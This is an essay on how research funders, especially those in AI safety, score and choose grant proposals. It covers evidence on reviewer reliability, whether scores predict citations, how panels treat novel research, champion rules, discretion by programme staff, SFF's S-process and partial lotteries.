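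Green-Lowe sent the five funders a draft a week before publication. Several sent corrections, which he said left his main point intact. While reading the draft, the LTFF's manager discovered that a meeting request from Green-Lowe had gone to his spam folder. One reader commented that the essay reflected a broader mismatch between the most valuable work, which is increasingly political, and funders, who prefer to stay neutral.

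Some grantmakers had answered Green-Lowe's objections. One warned that if a funder rewarded advocacy groups for meetings with Congress, the groups would schedule hundreds of useless ones. Green-Lowe replied that the funder could also score the quality of meetings. An LTFF manager doubted that any functional fund in the world had formal criteria, which is too strong, since AISI's panel judged proposals on five published criteria. The manager added that the LTFF deliberately employs people with different principles.

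Another LTFF manager once suggested measuring grants in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would count as 100 micro-dooms. He later decided such estimates were too hard to get right and grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative guesses. Green-Lowe thinks even a rough estimate would help, because it could show that one grant was likely to do ten times as much good as another.

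His third premise weakens the case for his own remedy. In the homelessness competitions, he could count the people who got a bed. If nobody can tell which AI governance grants worked, nobody can know how many points a meeting with Congress or an influential paper should earn, and the weights will reflect the taste of whoever writes them. Applicants could at least see and dispute those weights, and a grantmaker who scored each proposal before discussing it would leave a record to compare with the results.

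## How far reviewers agree, and whether their scores predict results

Written scores like those Green-Lowe wanted are useful only if they depend more on the proposal than on who reads it and are somewhat related to how the research turns out. Statisticians call the first property reliability and the second validity. Studies of grant review usually measure inter-rater reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals. It runs from 0 to 1, though estimates from small samples can fall slightly below zero.

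Reviewers can agree with each other without predicting results well, and the reverse is also possible. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, imagine two committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain. The committees would agree with each other and still choose badly. Now suppose a good safety proposal needs a sound proof, a feasible experiment and a route to practical use, and three specialists each score only the part they understand. If the three qualities are unrelated, the scores will show no agreement, but their average could still predict the proposal's value well.

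Low agreement is therefore a warning sign but doesn't prove that a panel is bad. Most disagreement is less clear-cut than this, though, and too much of it makes decisions unstable whatever the cause. *Why do reviewers disagree* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to taking someone's temperature twice within moments. The thermometer is still usable if the readings differ by 0.3 °C, but not if they differ by 3 °C.

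### Reviewers who score the same proposals

In the best-known early test, reported in 1981 by the sociologists Stephen and Jonathan Cole and the statistician Gary Simon, a second set of reviewers judged 150 proposals submitted to NSF. The researchers concluded that a proposal's outcome depended heavily on which reviewers it happened to get. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) lists a later analysis of 150 NSF proposals in which the reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.37. Averaging about four reviews raised it to between 0.48 and 0.68.

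The Coles found no more consensus among reviewers in physics than in the social sciences. They thought this was because no single set of beliefs dominates frontier research. If they were right, reviewers of AI safety proposals won't necessarily start to agree as the field matures.

A later study of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, gave a starker result. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers score 25 applications and estimated the reliability of their scores at zero. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. One of the researchers told Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that each reviewer was consistent but that reviewers differed in how they turned a number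 of weaknesses into a score.

The main objection is that NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. If the proposals are all fairly good, those differences shrink while reviewers disagree as much as before, so reliability falls even if the reviewers are no worse at their job. Erosheva and colleagues tested this on 2,076 NIH applications that covered the full range of quality. They estimated a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three, which they consider good. When they removed roughly the weakest 30%, the estimate fell to zero. They used the same scores to identify the weak applications and to measure agreement, which probably exaggerates the drop.

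The objection is sound, but it doesn't help much with funders' hardest decisions. A panel can look reliable because its members agree on which proposals are hopeless, but a selective funder has to choose among good ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81% to 82% of the time for the poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. Because AISI's panel saw only shortlisted proposals, its scores could easily have been less reliable than the Research Sponsors', even if its members were better judges.

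*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) used more reviewers and a somewhat wider range of proposals. It analysed scores from 412 scientists on 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. NIH had funded half of the proposals at the first attempt and the other half only after revision, and the reviewers read the original versions. Even with this wider range, the average of three reviewers had a reliability of only 0.2, and it would have taken 12 reviewers to reach 0.5.

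The reviewers in that study agreed most about the investigator. Forscher and colleagues suggest this may be because reviewers can count an applicant's publications and past grants, which is reliable but not necessarily valid. They agreed much less about a proposal's significance, where it would take 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. This is awkward for AI safety funders, who care a great deal about whether a project addresses an important risk. A funder that tried to make its reviewers more consistent could end up giving more weight to track records.

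The largest and most recent of these studies covers four Norwegian funders. Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications from 2013 to 2024. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across funders, and the average of all an application's reviews had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. They estimated that the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability.

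Correcting every score for the reviewer's usual severity would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement arose because individual reviewers reacted differently to particular applications. Reviewers assigned to assess applications more thoroughly disagreed about 6% less than ordinary panel members. Outside specialists disagreed about 15% more, perhaps because they noticed problems on which well-informed people differ. Training reviewers to use the scale in the same way would therefore probably help little, though clearer criteria might help somewhat more.

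High agreement among reviewers can be misleading. At the Foundation Dam, reviewers typically differed from an application's average score by about half a point on a seven-point scale, the smallest gap among the four funders. Yet the Foundation Dam also had the lowest reliability, because its applications received such similar scores that even small disagreements could change their ranking.

Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found very high agreement among reviewers in an EU fellowship and training programme, an apparent exception that the same effect may partly explain. They thought the high quality of the proposals might be one reason. If nearly every proposal gets a high score, reviewers' scores will be close together even if they disagree about which proposals are best.

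### How many reviewers a funder needs

A funder can make its scores more reliable by averaging more of them. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If one review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The formula comes from splitting the variation in scores into a part that all reviewers share, r, and a part specific to each reviewer, 1 − r. Averaging k reviews leaves the shared part unchanged but divides the rest by k, because the reviewers' individual errors partly cancel out. The reliability of the average is then r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which simplifies to the formula above.

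If r is 0.2, near the bottom of the Norwegian range, two reviewers give a reliability of 0.33, three give 0.43 and ten give 0.71. It takes sixteen to reach 0.8. The table compares these results with those for a lower and a higher r.

| Reliability of one review | Two reviewers | Three reviewers | Ten reviewers | Sixteen reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (roughly what Forscher and colleagues' result implies) | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
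| 0.20 (the example) | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.34 (Erosheva and colleagues, full range of NIH applications) | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

In December 2025 NSF lowered its minimum from three reviews to two. In the example, this reduces reliability from 0.43 to 0.33. Suppose one proposal is better than another by one standard deviation of true quality, a sizeable gap, and reviewers' errors follow a bell curve. With three reviewers for each proposal, the better one gets the higher average score about 73% of the time, compared with 69% with two reviewers and 92% with sixteen.

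The change therefore makes an already unreliable average slightly worse. Three reviewers were already too few to separate closely matched applications. When an NIH working group recommended at least four reviewers per application, Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008) calculated in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review* that NIH needed substantially more than four to justify the precision of its scores.

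If NSF requires at least two reviews per proposal instead of three, experts who can write 300 reviews can cover 150 proposals instead of 100. Programme officers could use some of the saved effort to get a third or fourth review of borderline proposals, where another opinion is most likely to change the result. If they use it only to clear the backlog faster, results for applicants near the funding line will depend more on luck.

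### What the formula assumes, and what discussion does to it

The formula assumes that the funder averages the scores, that the reviewers are interchangeable, and that the proposals vary as much in quality as those used to estimate r. Most importantly, it assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, so that a reviewer is no more likely to overrate a proposal if another reviewer has overrated it.

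Reviewers can break this assumption without meeting. Suppose r is 0.2, but half of the reviewers' agreement comes from a shared preference for famous universities. With sixteen reviewers, the funder would measure a reliability of 0.8 and might trust the scores, even though half of the agreement would have nothing to do with merit. Adding reviewers averages out individual quirks but not shared prejudices. This is a danger in AI safety, where many of the available reviewers know one another and have read the same arguments.

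Panel discussion breaks the assumption more directly, since reviewers hear one another's opinions before they give their final scores. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) studied this by recruiting 42 experienced NIH reviewers for four mock panels and giving them applications from the same pool of 25 on cancer research. In each panel, three assigned reviewers scored each application, and the panel then discussed the best-scoring half.

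Average agreement within a panel rose from 0.09 before discussion to 0.67 in the final scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05, as each panel had reached a different consensus. The comparison rests on only 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, so the exact figures are uncertain.

One application, called Molloy by the researchers, shows how this can happen. In two panels, the assigned reviewers started with the same average score of 3 on a nine-point scale where 1 is best. In one panel, all three reviewers had settled on a 4 when the chair remarked that this was "a very high score" given the concerns they had raised. All three promptly changed to a 5. That panel gave the application a final score of 50 on a scale from 10 to 90, while the other gave it 30.

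A funder that applied the Spearman–Brown formula to scores given after discussion would greatly overestimate their reliability, because three reviewers who all moved to a 5 after one remark do not provide three separate pieces of evidence. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that when reviewers defer to authority or stay close to the first number mentioned, their scores can converge without becoming more accurate. A Finnish study cited by Pier and colleagues divided 30 reviewers into two panels, gave both the same 65 applications, and found that discussion did not make the scores more reliable.

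Discussion can still be useful because a reviewer who has found a mistake in a proof can tell the others, and their scores should then move closer together for a good reason. These studies show that different panels did not converge, but not whether the final scores were more accurate. The sensible compromise is to record each reviewer's score before the meeting and keep it with the final score. The funder can then calculate reliability from the initial scores and see how often discussion changed the outcome.

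### Two committees, one set of papers

The evidence closest to AI safety comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which has twice sent a sample of papers to two separate committees. These experiments tested the whole review process, including reviewers' discussions and the final decision. However, they involved finished papers, which should be easier to judge than research proposals.

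In 2014 the organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, duplicated about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions so that two committees would review them. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or about 26%. Most of their agreement was on rejections, because both committees rejected most papers. The second committee accepted only 22 of the 43 papers that the first accepted. After correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in scores reflected opinions particular to the individual reviewer.

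The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the test with 882 papers, in part because researchers complained that rapid growth had made the reviewing worse. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) found no sign that it had. The two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and would have disagreed on 35% if each had accepted the same number at random. One committee rejected just over half of the papers that the other accepted, about the same share as in 2014.

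After the conference, the organisers showed the people who had overseen the disputed papers the other committee's reviews. In 48% of responses, they said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did they think the other committee had been right. In some cases, the committees reached different decisions because one had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

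Agreement was much lower for the best papers. If the conference had accepted only the papers chosen for talks or special mention, one committee would have picked 29 and the other 25, with just three in common, which is barely better than chance. The committees chose these papers partly for their appeal to a broad audience, which may be more subjective than quality, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied stricter standards in other ways. They concluded that making the conference more selective would probably make its decisions more arbitrary.

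This matters for AI safety because its funders are very selective. The Alignment Project funded one application in thirteen, while NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its submissions. If reviewers of safety proposals are about as consistent as those at NeurIPS, a second panel given the same applications would probably choose mostly different winners.

### Whether better scores lead to better research

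Reviewers could disagree this much and still provide useful information. The largest test of this is Li and Agha (2015), the subject of Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science*. They compared the review scores of 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 with the publications and citations the grants led to. They left out rejected applications because funding itself helps researchers publish, so including them would have made the reviewers look more perceptive than they were.

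NIH gives applications a percentile score, in which lower is better. Li and Agha found that a score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after they controlled for the field, the year, and the applicant's earlier publications, past grants, experience and institution. The link was stronger for the most-cited 0.1% of papers, of which there were 22% fewer. Reviewers therefore seem to have learned something from the proposals that they could not have got from the applicants' CVs.

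Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analysed the same data and found scores less predictive. NIH now rarely funds applications with scores worse than 20, so they looked only at the 102,740 grants that had scored 20 or better. Among these, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. Grants with scores of 2 or better received notably more citations, but scores from 3 to 20 had almost no predictive value. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

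Fang and colleagues also tested how well the scores separated the more cited half of the grants from the less cited half. If someone picked one grant at random from each half and guessed that the better-scored one was more cited, they would be right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The two analyses conflict less than they appear to. In the second, a score one percentile point better was associated with about ten more citations, and a score ten points better with nearly 100 more. That difference is substantial when averaged over thousands of grants. But citations varied so much from grant to grant, with a standard deviation of 574 in the full sample, that a ten-point difference is a poor guide to which of two particular grants will do better. NIH can reasonably claim that its scores improve its portfolio as a whole, even if an applicant rejected with a score of 15 could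 fairly object that the panel had little basis for preferring a rival with a 10.

Fang and colleagues narrowed the range of scores, which weakens any correlation, but they narrowed it to the range in which NIH actually has to choose. They also could not adjust citations for the year of the award. Li and Agha made better adjustments but included many grants with scores that would not win funding today. Neither analysis can show how the rejected applications would have turned out.

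About 1% of the grants in the first analysis had scores worse than 50, and NIH would normally have refused them. Within this group, the grants with worse scores received more citations. Li and Agha infer that when programme officers make rare exceptions, they pick projects that do better than their scores suggest. This supports letting staff overrule reviewers occasionally, but doesn't show that they would choose as well if they did so often.

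The evidence from NeurIPS is similar. Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations of the 2014 submissions seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers that the researchers could trace, scores correlated weakly with citations (0.22). The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at identifying those that would be highly cited.

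The conference also asked reviewers separately whether a paper might have a major impact. Their answers did predict citations among the accepted papers, but only slightly (0.16). This modestly supports scoring potential impact separately from technical quality, so that a reviewer who thinks an idea is important but doubts its rigour can record both opinions.

### What carries over to AI safety

None of these studies covers AI safety grants separately. Reviewer disagreement is the finding most likely to apply to them, since it has turned up in medicine, physics, the social sciences and machine learning. There is no obvious reason why reviewers of safety proposals would be an exception, and they have more to disagree about, including which dangers are real. The exact figures are less likely to apply, because reliability depends on the mix of proposals as well as on the reviewers. The same reviewers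 will look more reliable in an open call that attracts many irrelevant applications than in an invitation-only round.

The evidence on whether scores predict results is harder to apply, because citations are a poor measure of reduced risk. If a paper shows that a popular test for deception doesn't work and a developer quietly stops relying on the test, the paper may get few citations even though it prevented a serious mistake. Hundreds of researchers may cite a flawed benchmark because everyone else uses it. Citations also come largely from the community that supplies the reviewers, so a correlation between scores and citations may partly reflect that community's stable preferences.

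A safety funder could measure results in other ways, such as whether an independent team reproduced them or whether a developer adopted the method. It could also ask experts who had not seen the original scores to judge the finished work. But it would still have too few grants to test whether scores predict results. If scores explain only 1% of the variation in results, as Fang and colleagues found, the correlation is about 0.1. A funder would need roughly 780 grants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, and the Alignment Project made 60.

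Reliability is much easier to test, and a funder doesn't have to wait years to do it. It could copy NeurIPS and send a random tenth of its applications to a second set of reviewers. In a round the size of the Alignment Project's, this would mean reading about 80 expressions of interest a second time. That would be enough to estimate the correlation between the two sets of scores to within about 0.2. The funder should compare scores as well as decisions, because each set of reviewers would shortlist only about ten of the 80, too few for decisions alone to show much.

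### Testing a lone grantmaker

The reliability of a single grantmaker is at least as hard to establish. A panel routinely produces several scores for each proposal, so anyone with access to the records can calculate how closely the scores agree. When one person investigates a proposal and recommends a grant, there is no second judgement to compare with theirs. The process can look more consistent than a panel because no disagreement is visible, even if a colleague would have made the opposite choice.

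If a typical reviewer has a reliability of 0.2, as in the example, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a panel of three a reliability of 0.43. A grantmaker deciding alone would have to be more than twice as reliable as one reviewer to match the panel. That is possible, because someone who spends weeks on a proposal and talks to the applicant's former colleagues learns far more than a reviewer who reads it once. The Norwegian evidence is only mildly encouraging, since more thorough reviewing reduced disagreement by just 6%, but those reviewers did far less than a full investigation.

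One possible test is to have the same person score a proposal twice. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, reviewers repeated their scoring after two weeks and were only moderately consistent. A funder could slip a few disguised old proposals into a grantmaker's pile, but the grantmaker would probably recognise any that they had investigated properly. A grantmaker with a fixed prejudice would also pass this test easily, because the prejudice would affect both scores in the same way.

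A better test would have two grantmakers assess the same proposal independently. To avoid burdening the funder and the applicant with two full investigations, a funder could ask both grantmakers to read and score the same file before either contacts the applicant, and repeat this for a few dozen proposals a year. Coefficient's forecasts can't replace this comparison because they don't show whether a different investigator would have recommended the same grants.

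The LTFF could do it more cheaply if its managers wrote down their scores before reading the investigator's assessment.

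## Whether panels turn down unusual research

Expert panels might steer a funder away from unusual research even when their reviewers agree closely with one another. Critics say that ranking proposals by average score favors the ones nobody dislikes. They also think reviewers mark down ideas that depart from established work and from the reviewers' own. A champion rule, which lets one reviewer's strong support get a proposal funded, might offset the effect of averaging, but it can't help a proposal that every reviewer dislikes.

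In 1980, Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked NIH to fund three projects. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) reports that the reviewers liked two of them but were unanimously negative about the third, a way of targeting chosen genes in mammalian cells. NIH funded the application but strongly recommended that he drop that project. He put almost all his effort into it instead, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting techniques. A rule that lets a single reviewer champion a proposal would not have helped him, because no reviewer supported this project. He succeeded because he was able to spend the grant on it against NIH's advice.

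### What an average can hide

Suppose five reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 5. The safe proposal gets a 4 from every reviewer, and the divisive one gets 5, 5, 5, 2 and 1, an average of 3.6. Averaging favours the safe proposal. A majority vote would favour the divisive one, since three of the five reviewers scored it higher. A champion rule, such as the golden tickets NSF plans to test, would also favour the divisive proposal. Because it lets one reviewer's strong support be enough, it could fund even a proposal with scores of 5, 2, 2, 2 and 1.

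The right choice depends on how much more an outstanding project is worth than a good one. If the five scores are equally likely forecasts of how the project will turn out, the safe proposal is certain to be a 4, and the divisive one has a 60% chance of being a 5 and a 40% chance of being poor. If a 4 is worth 10 units and a poor project is worth nothing, the divisive proposal is the better bet when a 5 is worth more than about 17 units. If a 5 is worth 12, the divisive proposal has an expected value of 7.2, and the funder should choose the safe one. If a 5 is worth 100, as a believer in hits-based giving might expect, the divisive proposal has an expected value of 60, six times that of the safe one.

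This calculation assumes that the reviewers disagree because the project's outcome is uncertain. Their scores may instead reflect the proposal's quality plus their own errors. In that case, a lone 5 is mostly luck, and the funder should follow the average however valuable the best projects are. Adding reviewers also gives a proposal more chances of a lucky high score. If errors follow a bell curve, the highest of three scores will be 0.85 standard deviations too high on average, and the highest of five will be 1.16 too high. A champion rule therefore makes sense only if the best projects are worth far more than good ones and a reviewer's enthusiasm helps to identify them.

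### How reviewers treat novel proposals

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested whether reviewers mark down unusual research, using a real grant competition at a US medical school. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, which gave 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them. A librarian gave each proposal keywords, and the team measured novelty as the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

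Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. In a straight-line estimate, the most novel proposal scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel one, but most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. Among the more conventional proposals, scores rose with novelty.

This finding is less secure than the random assignment might suggest. Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers to proposals at random, but they could not randomize how novel each proposal was, so they had to adjust for other differences between the proposals. They had the necessary data for only 689 of the scores. They also could not rule out that highly novel proposals are worth less on average, in which case the reviewers were right to mark them down.

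The result on expertise is firmer, and it contradicts part of the critics' complaint. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. The reviewer whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the reviewer whose work was most distant, probably because specialists notice more flaws. A funder that sends some proposals to specialists and others to generalists may therefore put those sent to specialists at a disadvantage, whether or not the ideas are unusual.

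Other studies suggest that reviewers penalise risk. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites findings that high-risk research fared worse at the European Research Council and that scientists who did novel research got lower ratings and fewer awards in a Swiss programme. In *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) ran an experiment with mock review statements and found that as a proposal's risks increased, its innovation and significance counted for less in the overall score. This may be partly because the statements described the risks more specifically than the benefits. Real proposals often have the same imbalance, since it is easier to say how an experiment might fail than what a success would lead to.

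Some evidence suggests that reviewers do not always penalize unusual research. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied 3,561 reviews for ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy research. Reviewers who called a proposal "innovative", "ambitious" or even "risky" gave higher scores than those who did not. Calling it "novel" made no difference, and reviewers who called it "unrealistic" or "impossible" gave lower scores. ARPA-E had announced that it wanted high-risk ideas, so its reviewers may have been more tolerant of risk than most. If so, a funder can reduce the penalty for risk by telling reviewers that it wants such ideas.

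Group discussion may further reduce the chance that unusual ideas get funded. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites research in which one reviewer's negative information disproportionately affected the group's evaluation. In another study Wang cites, discussion moved about one application in ten across a likely funding line, more often down than up.

Some unusual research never reaches a panel. *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* (2024) collected 61 comments, most of them negative, about novelty and risk from 11 groups of researchers. Researchers complained that funders ask for breakthroughs but reward safe work, so people design projects to win grants instead of pursuing their most original ideas. These are the opinions of people who compete for grants, and they can't show how much good research has been lost. But if the researchers are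 right, a study of submitted proposals will underestimate the loss.

### The golden ticket, tested on rejected papers

Since 2017 Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in one of its programmes a golden ticket, which guarantees funding for one proposal. IFP, a US think tank, calls the method promising. In the Swiss data Wang examined, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line, so reviewers would have plenty of proposals to use the tickets on.

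It is harder to establish whether the tickets would pick good projects, because funders rarely learn what happened to the proposals they rejected. Wang avoided this problem by using papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes reviewers' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Many of the 10,625 rejected papers in the study later appeared elsewhere and were cited.

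Wang asked which rejected papers the conference should have accepted if it had had room for 10% more papers each year. One method ranked the rejected papers by average score. Another used the gap between a paper's highest and second-highest scores, adjusted for its average score and number of reviewers, to identify papers that one reviewer liked much more than the others did. Wang compared both methods with a lottery among all the rejected papers.

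Ranking papers by their average score worked best. The papers it picked averaged 7.75 percentile points higher in the citation rankings than papers with a lone enthusiast, with an uncertainty range of about 4 to 11 points. Papers with a lone enthusiast did about as well as papers drawn by lot, and even choosing the papers with the widest spread of scores worked better. Wang also cites a study of 49 journals in which reviewers disagreed about equally often at every level of novelty, so a rule that selects for disagreement won't necessarily find novel work.

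These results count seriously against the golden ticket, but they aren't conclusive. Averaging percentiles hides the rare successes that a champion rule is meant to catch, because a paper that transforms its field can't rise above the 100th percentile. A reviewer also gives up nothing by giving a high score, whereas someone with one ticket for 15 proposals might save it for an idea they had thought about carefully. A gap between scores can't capture that. Finally, Wang could trace later citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers.

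Wang's work suggests a better test for NSF. A successful golden-ticket project would show only that reviewers sometimes spot good work, so NSF should compare the ticket winners with the runners-up, the proposals that just missed funding on their average scores. One NIH institute has funded runners-up before, using extra stimulus money to support 165 grants below its usual cut-off. Researchers found no clear difference in citations per dollar between those grants and 458 above the cut-off.

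### When staff overrule the reviewers

ARPA-E lets its programme directors, technical experts hired for three-year terms, overrule reviewers. Outside experts score every full proposal, but the director decides what to recommend, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees. Goldstein and Kearney found that 55% of 165 completed projects would not have been funded if ARPA-E had ranked proposals by average score.

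The directors took the reviewers' scores into account. If they had ignored them, about 69% of their choices would have fallen below the cut-off. Among proposals with similar median scores, the directors tended to prefer those with a higher top score, while a low bottom score made no clear difference. They were also more likely to fund a proposal that a reviewer had called "creative", even after Goldstein and Kearney accounted for its average score. In interviews, staff gave other reasons for departing from the scores, such as wanting several different approaches to the same technical problem.

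The projects that the directors rescued did about as well as the others on early measures such as publications, patent applications and private investment. They were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, but with so few projects the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 20 points lower to 9 points higher. Projects whose lowest review score was poor were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, which supports the sceptical reviewers, but this could be chance because Goldstein and Kearney ran many such comparisons.

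The study could not follow the high-scoring proposals that the directors rejected. It therefore shows that the directors' discretion changed the portfolio without obvious short-term harm, but not that their choices produced better research than the reviewers' ranking would have. Kearney discloses that he invests for a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

From 1990 to 2006, NSF gave its staff a similar freedom on a smaller scale. Its programme officers could make exploratory grants, at first of up to $200,000, without any outside review. The scheme made 4,972 awards worth $284 million. Wagner and Alexander (2013) assessed it for NSF in *Evaluating transformative research programmes* and linked more than 10% of the projects to transformative results. They had expected about 10% to have significant outcomes and only 1% to have spectacular ones.

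One of the successes was an early grant for work on reading DNA by passing it through a tiny pore, an idea nobody had yet suggested in the refereed literature. The work helped found a new approach to rapid DNA sequencing. But the evaluators had no control group and chose their examples partly from grantees' own accounts, so they can't show that panels would have done worse with the same money.

The survey of grantees is more informative. A quarter said that an extremely important reason for seeking the grant was that a panel would find their idea too risky, new, controversial or far from accepted thinking. Of those who later submitted a regular NSF proposal for panel review based on their results, 73% won funding, 18% did not, and the rest were still waiting. This suggests that many unusual ideas lack early evidence and that a small grant can provide it. In AI safety, for example, a few months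 of salary and computing power might be enough to show whether a strange idea for detecting deception works on a small model.

NSF's programme officers hardly used this freedom. A 2001 review found that they spent about 0.6% of the agency's budget on these grants, although NSF allowed 5%. Wagner and Alexander suspect that NSF did not reward its staff for taking risks. ARPA-E's directors, by contrast, leave after a few years and have less reason to protect a safe record. In 2007 NSF replaced the scheme with two others, including EAGER, which funds exploratory work. NSF's *Funding Information* says the agency has no budget target for transformative research.

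In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) recommend the ARPA model for research that serves a practical mission and involves early-stage technologies. Much of AI safety research fits that description, though mathematical work on the theory of alignment may not.

### Freedom after the award

Scientists may also take more risks if funders give them more time. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large US research charity, supports people instead of projects, usually for five years at a time and with at least one renewal. NIH grants typically last three to five years, pay for a specified project and are hard to renew after a failure. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists the institute appointed from 1993 to 1995 with similarly accomplished scientists who had won early-career prizes and relied mainly on NIH.

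The institute's scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than the least cited paper they had written before their appointment. Their research topics changed more too. Greater talent alone would probably not lead to more poorly cited papers, so this pattern suggests that the scientists were taking bigger risks.

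This is weak evidence against panels, because the institute also uses them. A jury of senior scientists chooses its investigators, and another reviews them for renewal. The two groups differed in how long their funding lasted, how freely they could change direction, how good their feedback was and how much money they had. The institute also did not choose its scientists at random, and statistical adjustments can't remove every difference. A safety funder could reasonably conclude that it should let researchers change their plans and keep their funding after a bad year, but not that it should disband its panel.

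### How the S-process divides money without a consensus

SFF builds disagreement into its method more than most funders do. In its S-process, short for "Simulation Process", each recommender states how much the next dollar to each applicant would be worth, and how that value falls as the applicant receives more. An algorithm then lets the recommenders take turns allocating money to the applicant they value funding most at that point. They discuss the results, revise their figures and run the simulation again. The donors decide how much to defer to each recommender and can adjust the final sums.

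Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each have $200,000 to allocate in steps of $100,000. Ana is enthusiastic about a theory group and sees no value in a training fellowship. Ben likes the fellowship and sees no value in the theory group. Both think fairly well of a project to build a benchmark.

| Project | Ana's value for the first, second and third $100,000 | Ben's value for the first, second and third $100,000 |
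|---|---|---|
| Theory group | 10, 8, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Benchmark | 6, 5, 1 | 6, 5, 1 |
| Fellowship | 0, 0, 0 | 7, 3, 1 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the theory group, which she values at 10. Ben gives $100,000 to the fellowship, which he values at 7. Ana then gives the theory group a second $100,000, her best remaining option at 8. Ben values more money for the fellowship at only 3, so he gives the last $100,000 to the benchmark, which he values at 6. The theory group ends up with $200,000 and the other two projects with $100,000 each.

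If SFF averaged the two sets of values instead, the benchmark's first two steps would be worth 6 and 5, the theory group's would be worth 5 and 4, and the fellowship's first step would be worth 3.5, so the benchmark and the theory group would get $200,000 each and the fellowship nothing. Taking turns lets Ben fund something Ana thinks is worthless. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) says this is deliberate, and that it generally favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund".

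Recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) S-Process can differ widely. In 2025 SFF divided its 12 recommenders into a main group of six and two specialised groups of three. According to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), SFF recommended about $1.6 million for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and all but $46,000 of that came from one of the specialised groups, the "Freedom Track". The gap may exaggerate the disagreement between groups, because money from one group makes further money from another less valuable.

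SFF still used averages for part of its funding. In the same round, it added a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's values, weighting each person equally. This "Synthetic Mean Recommender" accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended, and none of the institute's money. It provided most of the recommended funding for FAR AI, a safety research organisation, which suggests that FAR AI had broad support but the separate groups had not fully funded it. Donors can therefore give most of their money to projects that a few people strongly favour and still reserve a share for projects that most people like.

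### Partial lotteries

A funder that distrusts both average scores and enthusiastic reviewers can use a partial lottery. Reviewers first reject the weak proposals, and a random draw then decides among those they can't separate. For example, a funder with 100 proposals and money for 30 might fund 15 that are clearly strong, reject 50 that are clearly weak and draw 15 more from the remaining 35, giving each of those a 43% chance.

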